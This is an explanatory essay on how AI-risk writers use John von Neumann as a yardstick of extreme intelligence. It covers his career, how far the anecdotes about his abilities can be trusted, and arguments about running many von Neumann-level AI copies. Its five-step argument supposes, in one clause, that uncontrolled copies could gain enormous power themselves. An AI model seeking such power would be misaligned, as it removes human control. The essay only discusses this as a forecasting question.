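# John von Neumann as a measure of extreme intelligence in arguments about AI risk

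## Who von Neumann was and why AI writers invoke him

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-American mathematician who also did major work in physics, economics, computing and weapons design. Colleagues who knew many of the great scientists of the age thought he had the quickest mind among them, and writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) now use his name as shorthand for the most capable human known. Some argue that if a computer program matched von Neumann, its owners could run many copies of it at once, and that this alone would transform the world. Others argue that minds far more capable than his are possible, so progress in AI need not stop near his level.

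### Life and work

Von Neumann grew up in Budapest, the eldest son of a wealthy Jewish banker. At 19 he published the definition of ordinal numbers (numbers for positions in finite or infinite sequences) that mathematicians still use. At 22 he finished two concurrent courses of study, a degree in chemical engineering in Zürich and a doctorate in Budapest. For the doctorate he worked out a system of axioms for set theory, the usual foundation of modern mathematics. He then taught in Berlin and Hamburg, and for a while wrote close to one major paper a month. He worked mainly on quantum physics and on operator theory, the study of transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. The mathematician Halmos (1973), his former assistant, thought it almost unfair to count these as two subjects, since von Neumann had done so much to join them.

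Around 1930 he moved to Princeton, where he became a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in 1933. He had already founded game theory, the mathematics of strategy, by proving a theorem in 1928 about two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern expanded the subject into a book. During the Second World War he worked for the Manhattan Project on the explosive charges that compressed the core of an implosion bomb. Afterwards he helped to create the digital computer, applied it to weather forecasting, and advised the US government on hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles. He was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission when he died of cancer at 53. Some earlier mathematicians covered more of pure mathematics than he did, and he did almost nothing in number theory or topology. The case for calling him the smartest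 human rests on the range of his work, from the foundations of logic to missile engineering, and on how little time he seemed to need in each new field.

### "Any man however clever"

People have measured imagined machines against the cleverest human for at least sixty years. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that outdid the best engineer but lost to the best logician would not meet this definition. Anyone applying it therefore needs some top human in mind, and Good did not name one.

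Good drew a conclusion from this definition that writers on AI have quoted ever since. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human. It could design an even better machine, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The argument leads to a series of improving machines, but it gives no reason to expect any particular speed or size of improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, opened his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph. He reframed the issue as a question of how fast a mind's abilities grow when it uses them to improve itself, and still called it an open problem.

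Present-day writers use slightly different terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Scott Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), informally described it as AI that equals or beats people at "just about any task". Superintelligence, the successor to Good's term, means a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI design, and the improved systems then do the same, faster. Good's definition did not include this increase in speed.

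Von Neumann's ability falls between AGI and superintelligence. A system could count as AGI by doing most human work at an ordinary professional standard without coming close to his ability, while a superintelligence would be far more capable than he was. Writers who call a system "von Neumann-level" mean that it is about as able as he was at learning and at solving hard problems across many fields. The label is informal and has no agreed test.

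I. J. Good thought the gap between a machine of ordinary human intelligence and an ultraintelligent one was narrow. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He gave no calculation for that figure.

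### Proof, unit and mark

AI writers invoke von Neumann in three distinct ways, and evidence that would support one may not support another.

Writers sometimes cite von Neumann as proof that such a mind can exist. He did his work with a human brain, so no law of nature forbids a physical system with his abilities. I. J. Good reasoned this way about people in general when he guessed that a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of every neuron in a man, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. If that man were von Neumann, the same budget would buy a far more capable machine. The reasoning is hard to fault, but it leaves open whether engineers can build such a system, how soon, and whether any method they now have would get them there.

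The name can also be a unit for counting AI labor, as when someone imagines a data center that holds a million von Neumanns. Good also used a genius as a unit early on, in his case the economist John Maynard Keynes. He borrowed an estimate that Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He added that this value could be positive or negative, since the machine might make the human race redundant. He doubted that anyone would put up even a "millikeynes", or about 100 million pounds, to build it. Such a unit is convenient because people can replace a vague question about machine ability with questions about how many minds there are and what they cost, but it doesn't show whether a million such minds would do a million times the work of one.

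Finally, von Neumann can serve as a level of intelligence that AI may surpass. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he gave his talk, described several possible futures. In one, progress fizzles and language models never become more than better versions of GPT-4, the leading model of the time. In another, AI keeps improving as fast as it had over the previous five years and will eventually "surpass you and me, surpass John von Neumann", and become to us what we are to chimpanzees, though it never treats us as we have treated them. Most of us find it hard to picture an intelligence that far above our own, and a known human between the reader and the machine makes it easier to imagine.

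Aaronson's sentence ranks levels of intelligence without saying how far apart they are. Yudkowsky's well-known scale, which places the village idiot and Einstein close together, also makes a claim about distances, and that claim needs its own argument. Nor could anyone say exactly when a machine had passed von Neumann. The forecast that Aaronson was willing to call falsifiable covered only games and contests with suitably objective rules and enough examples of play. He expected AI to match or beat the best human at these within years. Von Neumann's reputation did not rest on such contests, and Aaronson noted that they may not cover everything people care about.

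Von Neumann's name also appears in two terms that are unrelated to his intelligence. A "von Neumann architecture" is a computer design that keeps program and data in one memory, and "von Neumann probes" are hypothetical spacecraft that would build copies of themselves. His use as a measure of intelligence doesn't depend on his own remarks about machines either. Muehlhauser (2012) credits him with coming very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1949, when he argued that above a critical level of complexity, automata could build others more complex than themselves. He also spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vernor Vinge judged in *Technological Singularity* that von Neumann was thinking of normal technical progress rather than superhuman minds.

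### Why not Einstein, or a Nobel laureate?

Many writers use Einstein, the more famous genius, as an example of extreme intelligence. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who was a year ahead of von Neumann at school and later won a Nobel Prize, knew both men well and compared them more than once. In his memoirs, excerpted in Goodreads' *The Recollections Of Eugene P. Wigner Quotes*, Wigner says that no one he had known, Einstein included, had a mind "as quick and acute" as von Neumann's. But he adds that Einstein had a deeper understanding and a more original mind, and that von Neumann never produced anything equal to relativity.

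An earlier remark of Wigner's is a little hard to reconcile with his view that Einstein had the more penetrating mind. In *Interview of Eugene Wigner*, he told the historian Thomas Kuhn (1963) that scientists are distinguished mostly by perseverance and real interest. He said most of the scientists he knew, including Einstein, were bright people of normal intelligence who took more pleasure than others in inventing things. Von Neumann was the exception, with a brain that Wigner called phenomenal. The two remarks are consistent if Wigner was thinking of speed and sheer mental power in 1963, and in the memoirs of what a person can achieve by staying with one problem for years. On that reading, the two men can't simply be ranked on one scale, and "as smart as von Neumann" describes a particular kind of ability.

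Von Neumann's dealings with the logician Kurt Gödel show how quickly he could develop someone else's idea. Von Neumann had spent part of the 1920s trying to prove that mathematics is free of contradictions. At a conference in September 1930, Gödel announced that the usual systems of axioms, if consistent, always leave some statements undecidable, meaning that the axioms can neither prove nor refute them. Von Neumann saw the importance of this at once. By the end of the year he had derived a further result, that such systems cannot prove their own consistency, and wrote to tell Gödel, who already had it. Few people could have worked this out so quickly. *Ulam on von Neumann, Godel, and Einstein* (2019) reproduces a passage in which the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, a close friend, recalled that von Neumann's admiration for Gödel was mixed with disappointment at not having thought of undecidability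 himself.

Speed and generality may well be more useful to name when forecasting the effects of AI. Aaronson describes Einstein as the first person both smart and lucky enough to fill "the relativity niche", which somebody else would have filled later. If that is right, a great discovery depends partly on what a field is ready for, so nobody can promise one from a new mind, human or artificial. A mind that learns any subject quickly, however, is useful wherever it is put to work. But using von Neumann as the yardstick favors one side of a real disagreement. Anyone who thinks science advances mainly through rare and original ideas will want to know whether the machine can match Einstein or Gödel, and will find "von Neumann-level" irrelevant.

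The other rival is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He meant millions of instances of one model, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he again defined the model as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. But he also asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. That description is much stronger, and would presumably put every citizen of the country above von Neumann.

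Amodei's phrase has spread more widely than von Neumann's name because readers can understand it without knowing who he was. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained it to general readers as machines with Nobel-winning genius across numerous sectors, and Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's warning that such a country could be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. The phrase is a less clear measure, though, because it combines each worker's ability with the number of workers, which "a million von Neumanns" keeps separate. A Nobel Prize also rewards particular work, usually in one field. A laureate in chemistry may be no use as a programmer, so Amodei has to add "across most relevant fields" to convey the breadth that von Neumann's name already implies.

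### How his reputation reached AI writers

His colleagues praised him in these terms while he was alive, but recent books and articles have brought him to a wider public. Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography, *The Man from the Future* (2021), repeats Wigner's impression that in any conversation with von Neumann "only he was fully awake", though much of the book is about the mathematics. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: The Man From The Future* (2022), on a blog that many AI-risk writers read, points out that Bhattacharya gives more pages to set theory than to von Neumann's childhood. Alexander says people read such a book to gawk at "maybe the smartest man who ever lived". He separates some of the better-sourced stories from the doubtful ones, then asks, half joking, how to have children with "a von Neumann-level intellect". His answer involves being a Hungarian Jew and very, very rich. He is using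 "von Neumann-level" as a grade of intelligence, as AI writers do.

Benjamín Labatut's novel *The MANIAC* (2023) reached readers who would never open a biography of von Neumann. In *Like the Web Is Part of the Spider* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Josh Trapani explains that Labatut tells most of the story through first-person fragments in the voices of real people, such as the physicist Richard Feynman and von Neumann's tutor Gábor Szegő, but never in von Neumann's own. The novel's Szegő describes "a sinister, machinelike intelligence", but the words are Labatut's, not the real Szegő's testimony. The last quarter of the book jumps to 2016, when the program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, so readers meet von Neumann as a sort of forerunner of the machines.

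In *Americans to Celebrate*, a short portrait of von Neumann for The Free Press, Jordan Ellenberg (2025) calls him an "astounding polymath". The photo caption describes him as the man "who some say was the smartest man who ever lived", but does not identify who says this.

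## How far the stories about his abilities can be trusted

Von Neumann's reputation for intelligence rests on his published work and on what people remembered about him. The memories vary greatly in quality. Some are eyewitness accounts, others are general praise, and many are stories repeated until nobody could say where they began. *The Legend of John von Neumann*, by his former assistant Halmos, includes all three kinds. Halmos warned that many of the stories were "undocumented and unverifiable" and asked readers to apply this caveat to them all. He thought even the invented ones were worth telling, because the tales people make up about a hero hint at what he was like.

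### What witnesses saw

Halmos witnessed one of the best-attested examples of von Neumann's speed. Von Neumann was lecturing on rings of operators, a subject he had largely created, and said that they can be finite or infinite, and also discrete or continuous. He said that all four combinations occur, then wondered aloud whether they do. Halmos and others in the audience, who had been learning the subject from him for some time, needed about two seconds to check each combination, and perhaps ten seconds in all with some fumbling. Von Neumann said "Yes, they can" after two seconds, and was two sentences further on before they caught up. He had an advantage, since he knew the material better than anyone. But the story is easier to believe than most of the grander ones, because it makes a modest claim and comes from a witness who could follow the mathematics.

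In *The Princeton Mathematics Community in the 1930s* (Goldstine and Tucker, 1985), Herman Goldstine, a mathematician who worked with von Neumann on early computers, recalled that people would bring von Neumann a week's work and he would ask for the chalk after they had written half a line. Goldstine also said that when a visitor to the Institute for Advanced Study could not prove a theorem, von Neumann proved it for him at the blackboard. A few days later, at a party, the visitor admitted that he hadn't written the proof down, and von Neumann went through it again with a highball glass in his hand. Goldstine thought von Neumann and the physicist Enrico Fermi were probably the fastest thinkers he had ever met, each in his own field.

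Publication dates are better evidence than memories. In 1933 the mathematician Alfréd Haar proved that a notion of size now called Haar measure exists for a broad class of groups. Von Neumann saw the proof before it was published and realized that it was what he needed to solve an important case of the fifth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list. Halmos points out that von Neumann's solution appeared immediately after Haar's paper, in the same issue of the journal. As with Gödel's theorem, he had taken someone else's result further before most mathematicians had read it.

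### The fly and the computer

Two of the most popular stories are about arithmetic, and in both it is possible to work out how hard the task was.

In the first, as Halmos tells it, two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride toward each other, each at 10 miles an hour. A fly leaves the front wheel of one bicycle at 15 miles an hour, flies to the other, turns around, and keeps going back and forth until the wheels crush it. How far does it fly? The quick way is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. The slow way is to add up the separate trips. On the first trip the fly and the oncoming cyclist approach each other at 25 miles an hour, so they meet after 20/25 = 0.8 hours, when the fly has gone 12 miles. By then the cyclists are only 4 miles apart, a fifth of the original distance, so the next trip is a fifth as long. The trips are 12, 2.4, 0.48 miles and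 so on, which add up to 12/(1 − 0.2) = 15 miles.

Von Neumann answered at once, and the disappointed questioner said he must have heard the trick before. Von Neumann asked, "What trick?" and said he had just summed the infinite series.

Summing the series is easier than it sounds. Anyone who works out that the fly's first trip is 12 miles, and notices that each trip is a fifth of the last, can finish with a school formula. A good mathematician might need well under a minute. Doing it instantly would still be impressive, but von Neumann loved jokes, and his reply would also work as a joke from someone who had seen the trick. The story is better sourced than most, since Futility Closet points to an old video in which Eugene Wigner tells it, with the physicist Max Born as the questioner. Halmos doesn't name the questioner. In another retelling, a dinner hostess asks the question, the cyclists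 start 100 miles apart, and the fly travels at 20 miles an hour.

The other story is a race against the Institute's new electronic computer at its first preliminary test. Someone suggested a problem about powers of 2, von Neumann and the machine started together, and von Neumann finished first. Halmos doesn't say who watched the race, and he gives the question only as "something of this kind": what is the smallest power of 2 whose fourth digit from the right is 7? The answer is 2^21, or 2,097,152, which takes 21 doublings from 1. Someone who knows that 2^10 is 1,024 needs only 11 doublings, and can ignore everything except the last four digits. If the real problem was similar, many people who are good at mental arithmetic could have competed with the machine.

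Accounts of a practical joke on von Neumann show how the details of such stories change. In *Passing of a Great Mind*, an obituary for *LIFE* magazine (Blair, 1957), a friend spends a week on a calculation and then asks von Neumann for help with it at a party. While von Neumann works through it in his head, the friend announces each result before he can, and von Neumann sulks for weeks. In Halmos's version, the joker is a young scientist at an army proving ground who has spent over half a day on the calculation, and Halmos gives the three answers as 2.31, 7.49 and 11.06. Something like this probably happened, but the precise figures don't make the later version more trustworthy.

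### Praise from colleagues

The most extravagant tribute comes from Hans Bethe, who ran theoretical physics at Los Alamos. In 1957, Blair quoted him as having "sometimes wondered" whether such a brain indicated "a species superior to that of man". The remark is firmer on the jacket of Macrae's 1992 biography, *John von Neumann*, where Bethe had "always thought" that von Neumann belonged to "a new species, an evolution beyond man". In *Biographies of Von Neumann. Was he a new species?*, Clark (1997) passed on the later wording to the Extropians, an early internet mailing list for people who hoped technology would overcome human limits.

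Halmos took nearly the opposite view. He thought some heroes have an "extra-human spark" while others are like the rest of us but much more so, and he put von Neumann in the second group. He wrote that von Neumann thought clearly all the time, while most people can do so some of the time.

Wigner's description of von Neumann as the quickest and most acute mind he had known comes from memoirs he published at about 90 with a co-writer. One Percent Rule's *The Architect of Tomorrow* quotes the passage more fully. In it, Wigner compares von Neumann with Planck, Heisenberg, Dirac and others, and says he had often made this remark in front of them and "no one ever disputed me". The story might be weak evidence on its own because Wigner had polished it over so many years, but he had already told Thomas Kuhn in 1963 that von Neumann's brain was exceptional.

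George Pólya, who taught von Neumann in Zürich, called him "the only student I was ever afraid of", because he would come up after a lecture with the solution to a problem Pólya had just described as unsolved. Halmos quotes this without saying where Pólya said it. Blair's obituary includes Edward Teller's joke that von Neumann was a rare mathematician who could "descend to the level of the physicist". Teller's better-known joke is that von Neumann talked to Teller's three-year-old son as an equal, and that Teller wondered if he did the same with everyone else. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* repeats this joke, also without an original source.

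People rarely list a dead friend's failings in a tribute. Still, the scientists who praised von Neumann were among the ablest of the century and had no need to flatter him, and several of them singled out his speed. Their praise is good evidence of where he stood among the people they knew, but not of how far ahead he was or how he compared with people they never met.

### Did he remember everything he read?

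Goldstine is also the source of the best story about von Neumann's memory. In a 1972 book on the history of computing, excerpted in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An early history of computing at Princeton*, he wrote that von Neumann could read a book or article once and quote it word for word, even years later. As a test, Goldstine asked him how *A Tale of Two Cities* started. Von Neumann recited the first chapter for ten or fifteen minutes, until he was told to stop. Goldstine witnessed the recitation, but he could not have seen how von Neumann had learned the chapter, and he qualified his claim that one reading was enough with "as far as I could tell".

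The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel argues in *John von Neumann Shot Lightning From His Arse*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, that this story and many others are inflated. He cites Macrae, who wrote that von Neumann prepared for a move to America by reading selected English books, fast but with such concentration that he remembered every word of the passages he chose, and that this practice enabled him to recite Dickens at 50. Hoel concludes that von Neumann had memorized the chapter on purpose to improve his English. Alexander objected in the comments that Macrae is describing a general habit, and may mention Dickens only because Goldstine happened to ask for it. Macrae's passage allows either reading. On both, von Neumann had put effort into particular texts and could still recite one decades later. That is a remarkable memory, but a more ordinary kind than one that keeps everything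 after a single reading.

Other details fit this account. Macrae says that von Neumann picked subjects out of encyclopedias to learn by heart, including the trial of Joan of Arc and the battles of the American Civil War, and Halmos lists both among von Neumann's special areas of knowledge. Blair reports that when von Neumann's brother read *Faust* to him in the hospital, von Neumann recited the first lines of the next page each time his brother turned one. *Faust* is the sort of work that an educated German-speaking family might memorize. Von Neumann was also bad at names and faces all his life.

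The telephone-book story has weaker support. Hoel traces the claim that von Neumann memorized telephone listings as a child to a 1993 book by William Poundstone, who he thinks misread Halmos. But Blair had already reported in 1957 that by the age of eight von Neumann could memorize a column of names, addresses and numbers on sight, as a trick. Halmos repeated the story with the qualifier "it is said" and gave no age. Hoel also suspects that the story grew out of a joke, since von Neumann used to say that he knew all the numbers in the Manhattan telephone book and only needed the names to go with them. That may be right. Neither Blair nor Halmos names anyone who saw the trick.

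### Eight-digit numbers at the age of six

Hoel makes a similar mistake about the most famous childhood story, that von Neumann could divide one eight-digit number by another in his head when he was six. He traces the story to a popular 2007 book, whose author he thinks misremembered a line of Macrae's about the adult von Neumann. But Halmos printed the story in 1973, as Hoel's own footnote shows, and Blair printed it in almost the same words in 1957.

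The story's early appearance in print doesn't show that anyone witnessed the feat, however. Blair gave no source, and Halmos, who may have copied Blair, put the story among those he couldn't vouch for. The feat also became harder in one retelling. Alexander's review has "divide", but the SSC Podcast audio version has "multiply", which is much more difficult. Dividing one eight-digit number by another always gives a result less than 10, so the whole-number part of the answer is a single digit, while multiplying them gives a number with 15 or 16 digits.

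A reader of Hoel's essay found a passage in Macrae that casts doubt on the stories of von Neumann's mental arithmetic as a child. His grandfather could multiply numbers in the thousands or even millions in his head, and the six-year-old von Neumann would "laboriously" check the results with pencil and paper, delighted to find them correct. People retelling the story could easily have credited the grandfather's skill to the grandson, though nobody has shown that they did.

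### Tutoring or heredity

Hoel accepts that von Neumann was a genius, but thinks an exceptional education explains much of his ability. Governesses and tutors taught him at home until he was about ten, and at family meals his father had everyone present something for discussion. His high school teacher László Rátz arranged for Michael Fekete, a young university mathematician, to tutor him at home, which Fekete did for all eight years of high school. Von Neumann wrote his first paper at 17 or 18, with Fekete as co-author, on a topic in Fekete's specialty.

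Hoel argues that the trustworthy reports of von Neumann's early brilliance date from after this tutoring began. Wigner did not meet him until von Neumann was 12. The mathematician Gábor Szegő, according to his wife, came home from his first meeting with von Neumann with tears in his eyes. Macrae's dates would make von Neumann 11 or 12 at the time, but Hoel found that Szegő was away at war then, so von Neumann was probably 15 or 16.

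Alexander had once argued the reverse, that a child who could do such things by ten would have become a great mathematician even if his teachers had neglected him. That argument depends on the childhood feats, which are the least reliable part of the record. He makes a better argument, which doesn't need them, in a reply in the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective. Rich families all over Europe hired tutors, and he sees no evidence that Budapest's were better. People call the city's high schools superb mainly because of their graduates. He could find nothing unusual in the schools' methods except perhaps the mathematics competitions, which Hungary still holds without producing another such generation.

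Alexander prefers to explain it by which families moved to Budapest. Macrae thought that prosperous, ambitious Jewish families tended to settle there while poorer ones sailed for New York. If ability is partly inherited, the children of those families would have been unusually able before any tutoring. Talent can also lead to tutoring. Rátz found special teachers for von Neumann after the boy had impressed him, and Hoel concedes that something must have caught Rátz's attention. Neither of von Neumann's two brothers, who sat at the same dinner table, became a great mathematician.

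This seems enough to show that education alone didn't make him what he was, but not that heredity alone would have, because families who pass on ability also pass on libraries, money and high expectations. Wigner rejected the idea of genetic superiority and credited the schools and "our forced emigration". Nobody can tell from a single life how much each contributed. Both sides agree that von Neumann had the ability as an adult, and his use as a yardstick depends on that rather than on where it came from.

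### What he found difficult

Halmos once saw von Neumann puzzled by a rectangle on a blackboard with arrows along its sides, the standard way to draw a torus (the surface of a doughnut) as a flat sheet with its opposite edges joined. Most graduate students knew this, but von Neumann had never come across topology. In the early 1940s his friend Ulam gave him a sort of doctoral examination to look for gaps in his knowledge, and he did not satisfactorily answer questions in differential geometry, number theory and algebra. The two men decided that such examinations might not mean much.

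He also seems to have been less good at problems that couldn't be solved quickly. A member of the Institute who had worked with both him and Einstein told Blair that Einstein would think about something for years, while von Neumann "either solved it right away or not at all". Blair added that von Neumann worked for much longer on problems he cared about, such as game theory. The member's account fits Wigner's comparison of the two men, which Hoel at first presented as being about the smartest man of all time. Hoel changed this to the greatest scientific mind after readers pointed out that Wigner may not have equated the two.

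Von Neumann could be wrong in his own fields too. He told Goldstine that while trying to prove the opposite of Gödel's theorem, he dreamed part of a proof on two successive nights. He said it was lucky for mathematics that he hadn't dreamed on the third. He also published a proof that hidden properties of particles could not explain quantum mechanics. The proof contained an error that the physicist John Bell later called "silly".

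The dispute over the computer is about whether von Neumann got credit for other people's ideas. At the University of Pennsylvania, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly built ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and were planning a successor, EDVAC, that would keep its program in the same memory as its data. Work on EDVAC was just beginning when von Neumann first visited in 1944, according to an introduction to his *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. In that report he described the design in abstract terms, with idealized neurons in place of vacuum tubes, and Goldstine sent it out with only von Neumann's name on it. The design became known as the von Neumann architecture. In a letter quoted by Hoel, Mauchly complained that "Johnny was rephrasing our logic, but it was still the SAME logic".

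Mauchly had an obvious personal stake in the matter, and Hoel later accepted that von Neumann had probably added at least one new element, a way for a program to change the memory addresses it refers to. But the stored-program computer shouldn't count as von Neumann's sole invention. It is better evidence that he could see what mattered in someone else's idea and quickly give it a clear general form, a talent even his admirers described. Macrae wrote that von Neumann "borrowed (we must not say plagiarize) anything from anybody".

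Even without the stories that lack a witness, von Neumann was exceptionally fast in the judgment of people who were very fast themselves. His publications show his range and output. Halmos counted more than 150 papers, about 60 of them in pure mathematics, 20 in physics and 60 in applied mathematics, including statistics, game theory and computing. But nobody measured his ability against other people's under the same conditions. Fermi once joked to a younger physicist that von Neumann could calculate in his head ten times as fast as Fermi could, and in Halmos's lecture story he is about five times as fast as a room of people who knew the subject. These two anecdotes are almost the only basis for putting a number on his lead over other able scientists.

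## What many copies of a von Neumann-level mind could do

The argument that a great many von Neumann-level programs would transform the world depends only on von Neumann's ability to learn almost any technical subject quickly and then do original work in it, which his publications are enough to establish. It doesn't depend on the telephone-book stories or on exactly how far he was ahead of Fermi.

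### The argument in steps

In an online debate about whether extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes supposed that engineers could run algorithms like the human brain's on a computer chip. The result would be "a civilization of billions of John von Neumann's", who could clone themselves instantly, bring in copies of anyone else whose talents they needed, and think much faster than ordinary people. Byrnes expected them to surpass human civilization within a couple of years.

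Byrnes's opponent suspected that the returns to intelligence fall off steeply around the top of the human range. Byrnes replied that this hardly matters, because his argument assumes nothing about minds smarter than von Neumann. He expects AI systems to become smarter than that, but he left this out of the argument.

The argument has five steps:

1. Von Neumann's brain was a physical object, so a physical system can have his abilities.
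2. Software can have them too, and engineers will find a way to produce it.
3. Copying the finished program costs almost nothing, and running each copy costs less than employing a person.
4. The copies can learn new fields, as he did, and can work faster than people.
5. A great many such workers would transform science and technology, and would give enormous power to whoever controlled them, or to the copies themselves if nobody did.

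Step 1 is hard to deny. Step 2 is a much bigger assumption, and von Neumann's existence doesn't support it. Byrnes assumes step 2 and makes a claim about what would follow.

### How many copies could run

A company that has trained a large model already has the machines to run many copies of it, because training takes far more computation than running a single copy. Suppose training takes 10^27 arithmetic operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The machines then perform about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second. If one von Neumann-level mind thinking at human speed needs 10^15 operations per second, the same machines could run about 116,000 copies once training ends.

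Neither input is a measurement. The first is a round number for a very large training run. The second is a guess at how much computation a human brain does, and such guesses vary by factors of a hundred or more. A program as able as von Neumann might also need much less computation than his brain did, or much more. The answer changes in proportion:

| Training operations | Length of training | Operations per second for each mind | Copies |
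|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 100 days | 10^15 | 116,000 |
| 10^27 | 200 days | 10^15 | 58,000 |
| 10^28 | 100 days | 10^15 | 1.16 million |
| 10^27 | 100 days | 10^17 | 1,160 |
| 10^27 | 100 days | 10^13 | 11.6 million |

Running a billion copies at 10^15 operations per second each would take more than 8,000 times the machines in the first row. Byrnes's "billions" of copies would therefore require far more chips, or much more efficient programs, than one company is likely to have when it finishes training the model.

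These sums also ignore memory, which can limit how many copies a chip can run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) based their estimate on memory instead. They used projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips could be built, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run, counting one continuously running session of a model as an agent. They concluded that the hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Because agents can run day and night, every day of the week, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

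So the numbers in the copies argument are no longer far-fetched, at least for working hours. But Li and Bye don't claim that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's, let alone von Neumann's.

### Cost, retraining and sameness

Byrnes's opponent thought the argument ignored economics, because running even one von Neumann might be expensive. Byrnes answered that he had compared estimates of the brain's computation with chip prices and concluded that an AGI would be cheaper than a human employee very soon after anyone could build one. The direction of recent prices supports his view. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. The first von Neumann-level program could still be very expensive to run, and how long it stayed expensive would matter a great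 deal to its owner's rivals.

The opponent then objected that the copies would have to retrain for each new job. Byrnes agreed that von Neumann didn't know SQL, a database query language invented after his death, but argued that he would have learned it quickly and probably become extremely good at it. Byrnes sees intelligence mainly as the ability to figure out things one doesn't yet know how to do, and anyone who invents a new technology has to start without understanding it.

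Von Neumann's career fits this reply. Halmos describes a sharp break around 1940, when von Neumann, until then a leading pure mathematician, turned to shock waves, ballistics, detonation and meteorology. But one of his habits would be wasteful in a large group. He found it quicker to work out known results than to look them up, and he sometimes worked them out again when a later paper needed them. This did little harm when one man did it, but a hundred thousand copies would need some way to share their results to avoid repeating each other's work.

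The objection about sameness is that human groups achieve more than individuals because their members specialize, so a group of identical von Neumanns would be less useful than it sounds. Byrnes replied that copies can specialize too. A copy who wanted to build a chemical factory could make a dozen more and have one learn chemical engineering, another accounting and another industrial automation. For common subjects like accounting, someone would already be selling a trained copy. The opponent accepted this, and the remaining disagreement was mostly about speed. The opponent said the training would take time, and Byrnes answered that a delay of a few years would make little difference, though one of centuries would make him reconsider.

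But specialized training may not remove weaknesses that all the copies share. Halmos thought von Neumann admired and perhaps envied people with "flashes of irrational intuition", which can change the direction of a science. If he lacked this gift, every copy would lack it too, whatever it studied. Byrnes suggested training other AGIs from scratch with different designs, so that they would have different strengths and weaknesses. He doubted this would be necessary, but admitted he was speculating. His suggestion also changes the argument a little, because it requires several successful designs instead of one.

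### Weaker systems will probably come first

Less capable AI systems that need less computing power will probably arrive before copies of a von Neumann-level mind, and in much greater numbers. The copies argument is often pictured instead as a sudden jump from no artificial workers to a civilization of geniuses. Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient model. That is at least ten times as many agents as it could run using the most capable models.

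When a von Neumann-level program appeared, it would have to compete for chips with weaker programs that could already do most ordinary work. The weaker programs might also have made many of the easier discoveries, so the first copies of the von Neumann-level program would add less than they would today. Byrnes's opponent made the related point that the first AGIs won't resemble people at all, and will be superhuman at some things and worse than humans at others.

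This objection seems right about the transition, but it doesn't refute the argument. Some problems are too hard for any number of ordinary workers, and the owner of the chips would want the best minds available for those. If the objection is right, von Neumann-level software is less likely to take the world by surprise, but the total change may be larger, since the copies would have billions of assistants.

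### Two limits on adding workers

A million researchers produce less than a million times as much as one, because they repeat each other's work and solve the easiest problems first. Nobody knows how output would grow with the number of copies of a single mind. If it grew as the square root of that number (a power of 0.5), a million copies would produce a thousand times as much as one copy. With a power of 0.7, they would produce about 16,000 times as much, and with a power of 0.3, only 63 times as much.

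These gains are relative to a single copy, but the world already has many researchers. Under the square-root rule, doubling a field from one million to two million equally able researchers would increase its output by only about 41%. The copies argument therefore holds only if von Neumann's ability makes each copy worth many ordinary researchers, or if the copies far outnumber the existing workforce.

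The other limit comes from work that can't be hurried. A drug trial takes as long as the patients take to respond. If a share *w* of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the time is spent waiting and the rest goes a thousand times faster, the speedup is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. Even with infinitely fast thinkers, it couldn't exceed 10. In AI research, many of the experiments are training runs, which would compete with the copies for the same machines.

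However, able researchers can reduce the share of the work that has to wait. They can choose better experiments or replace some of them with calculation. Von Neumann did this himself as an early advocate of using computers to study problems in fluid flow and weather that the mathematics of the day couldn't solve. Even a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of progress into one. In a reply to a reader on Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, its author conceded that the reader might be right about Amdahl's law. But he thought that even if AI improved at engineering and not at research, firms would still become faster and need less labor.

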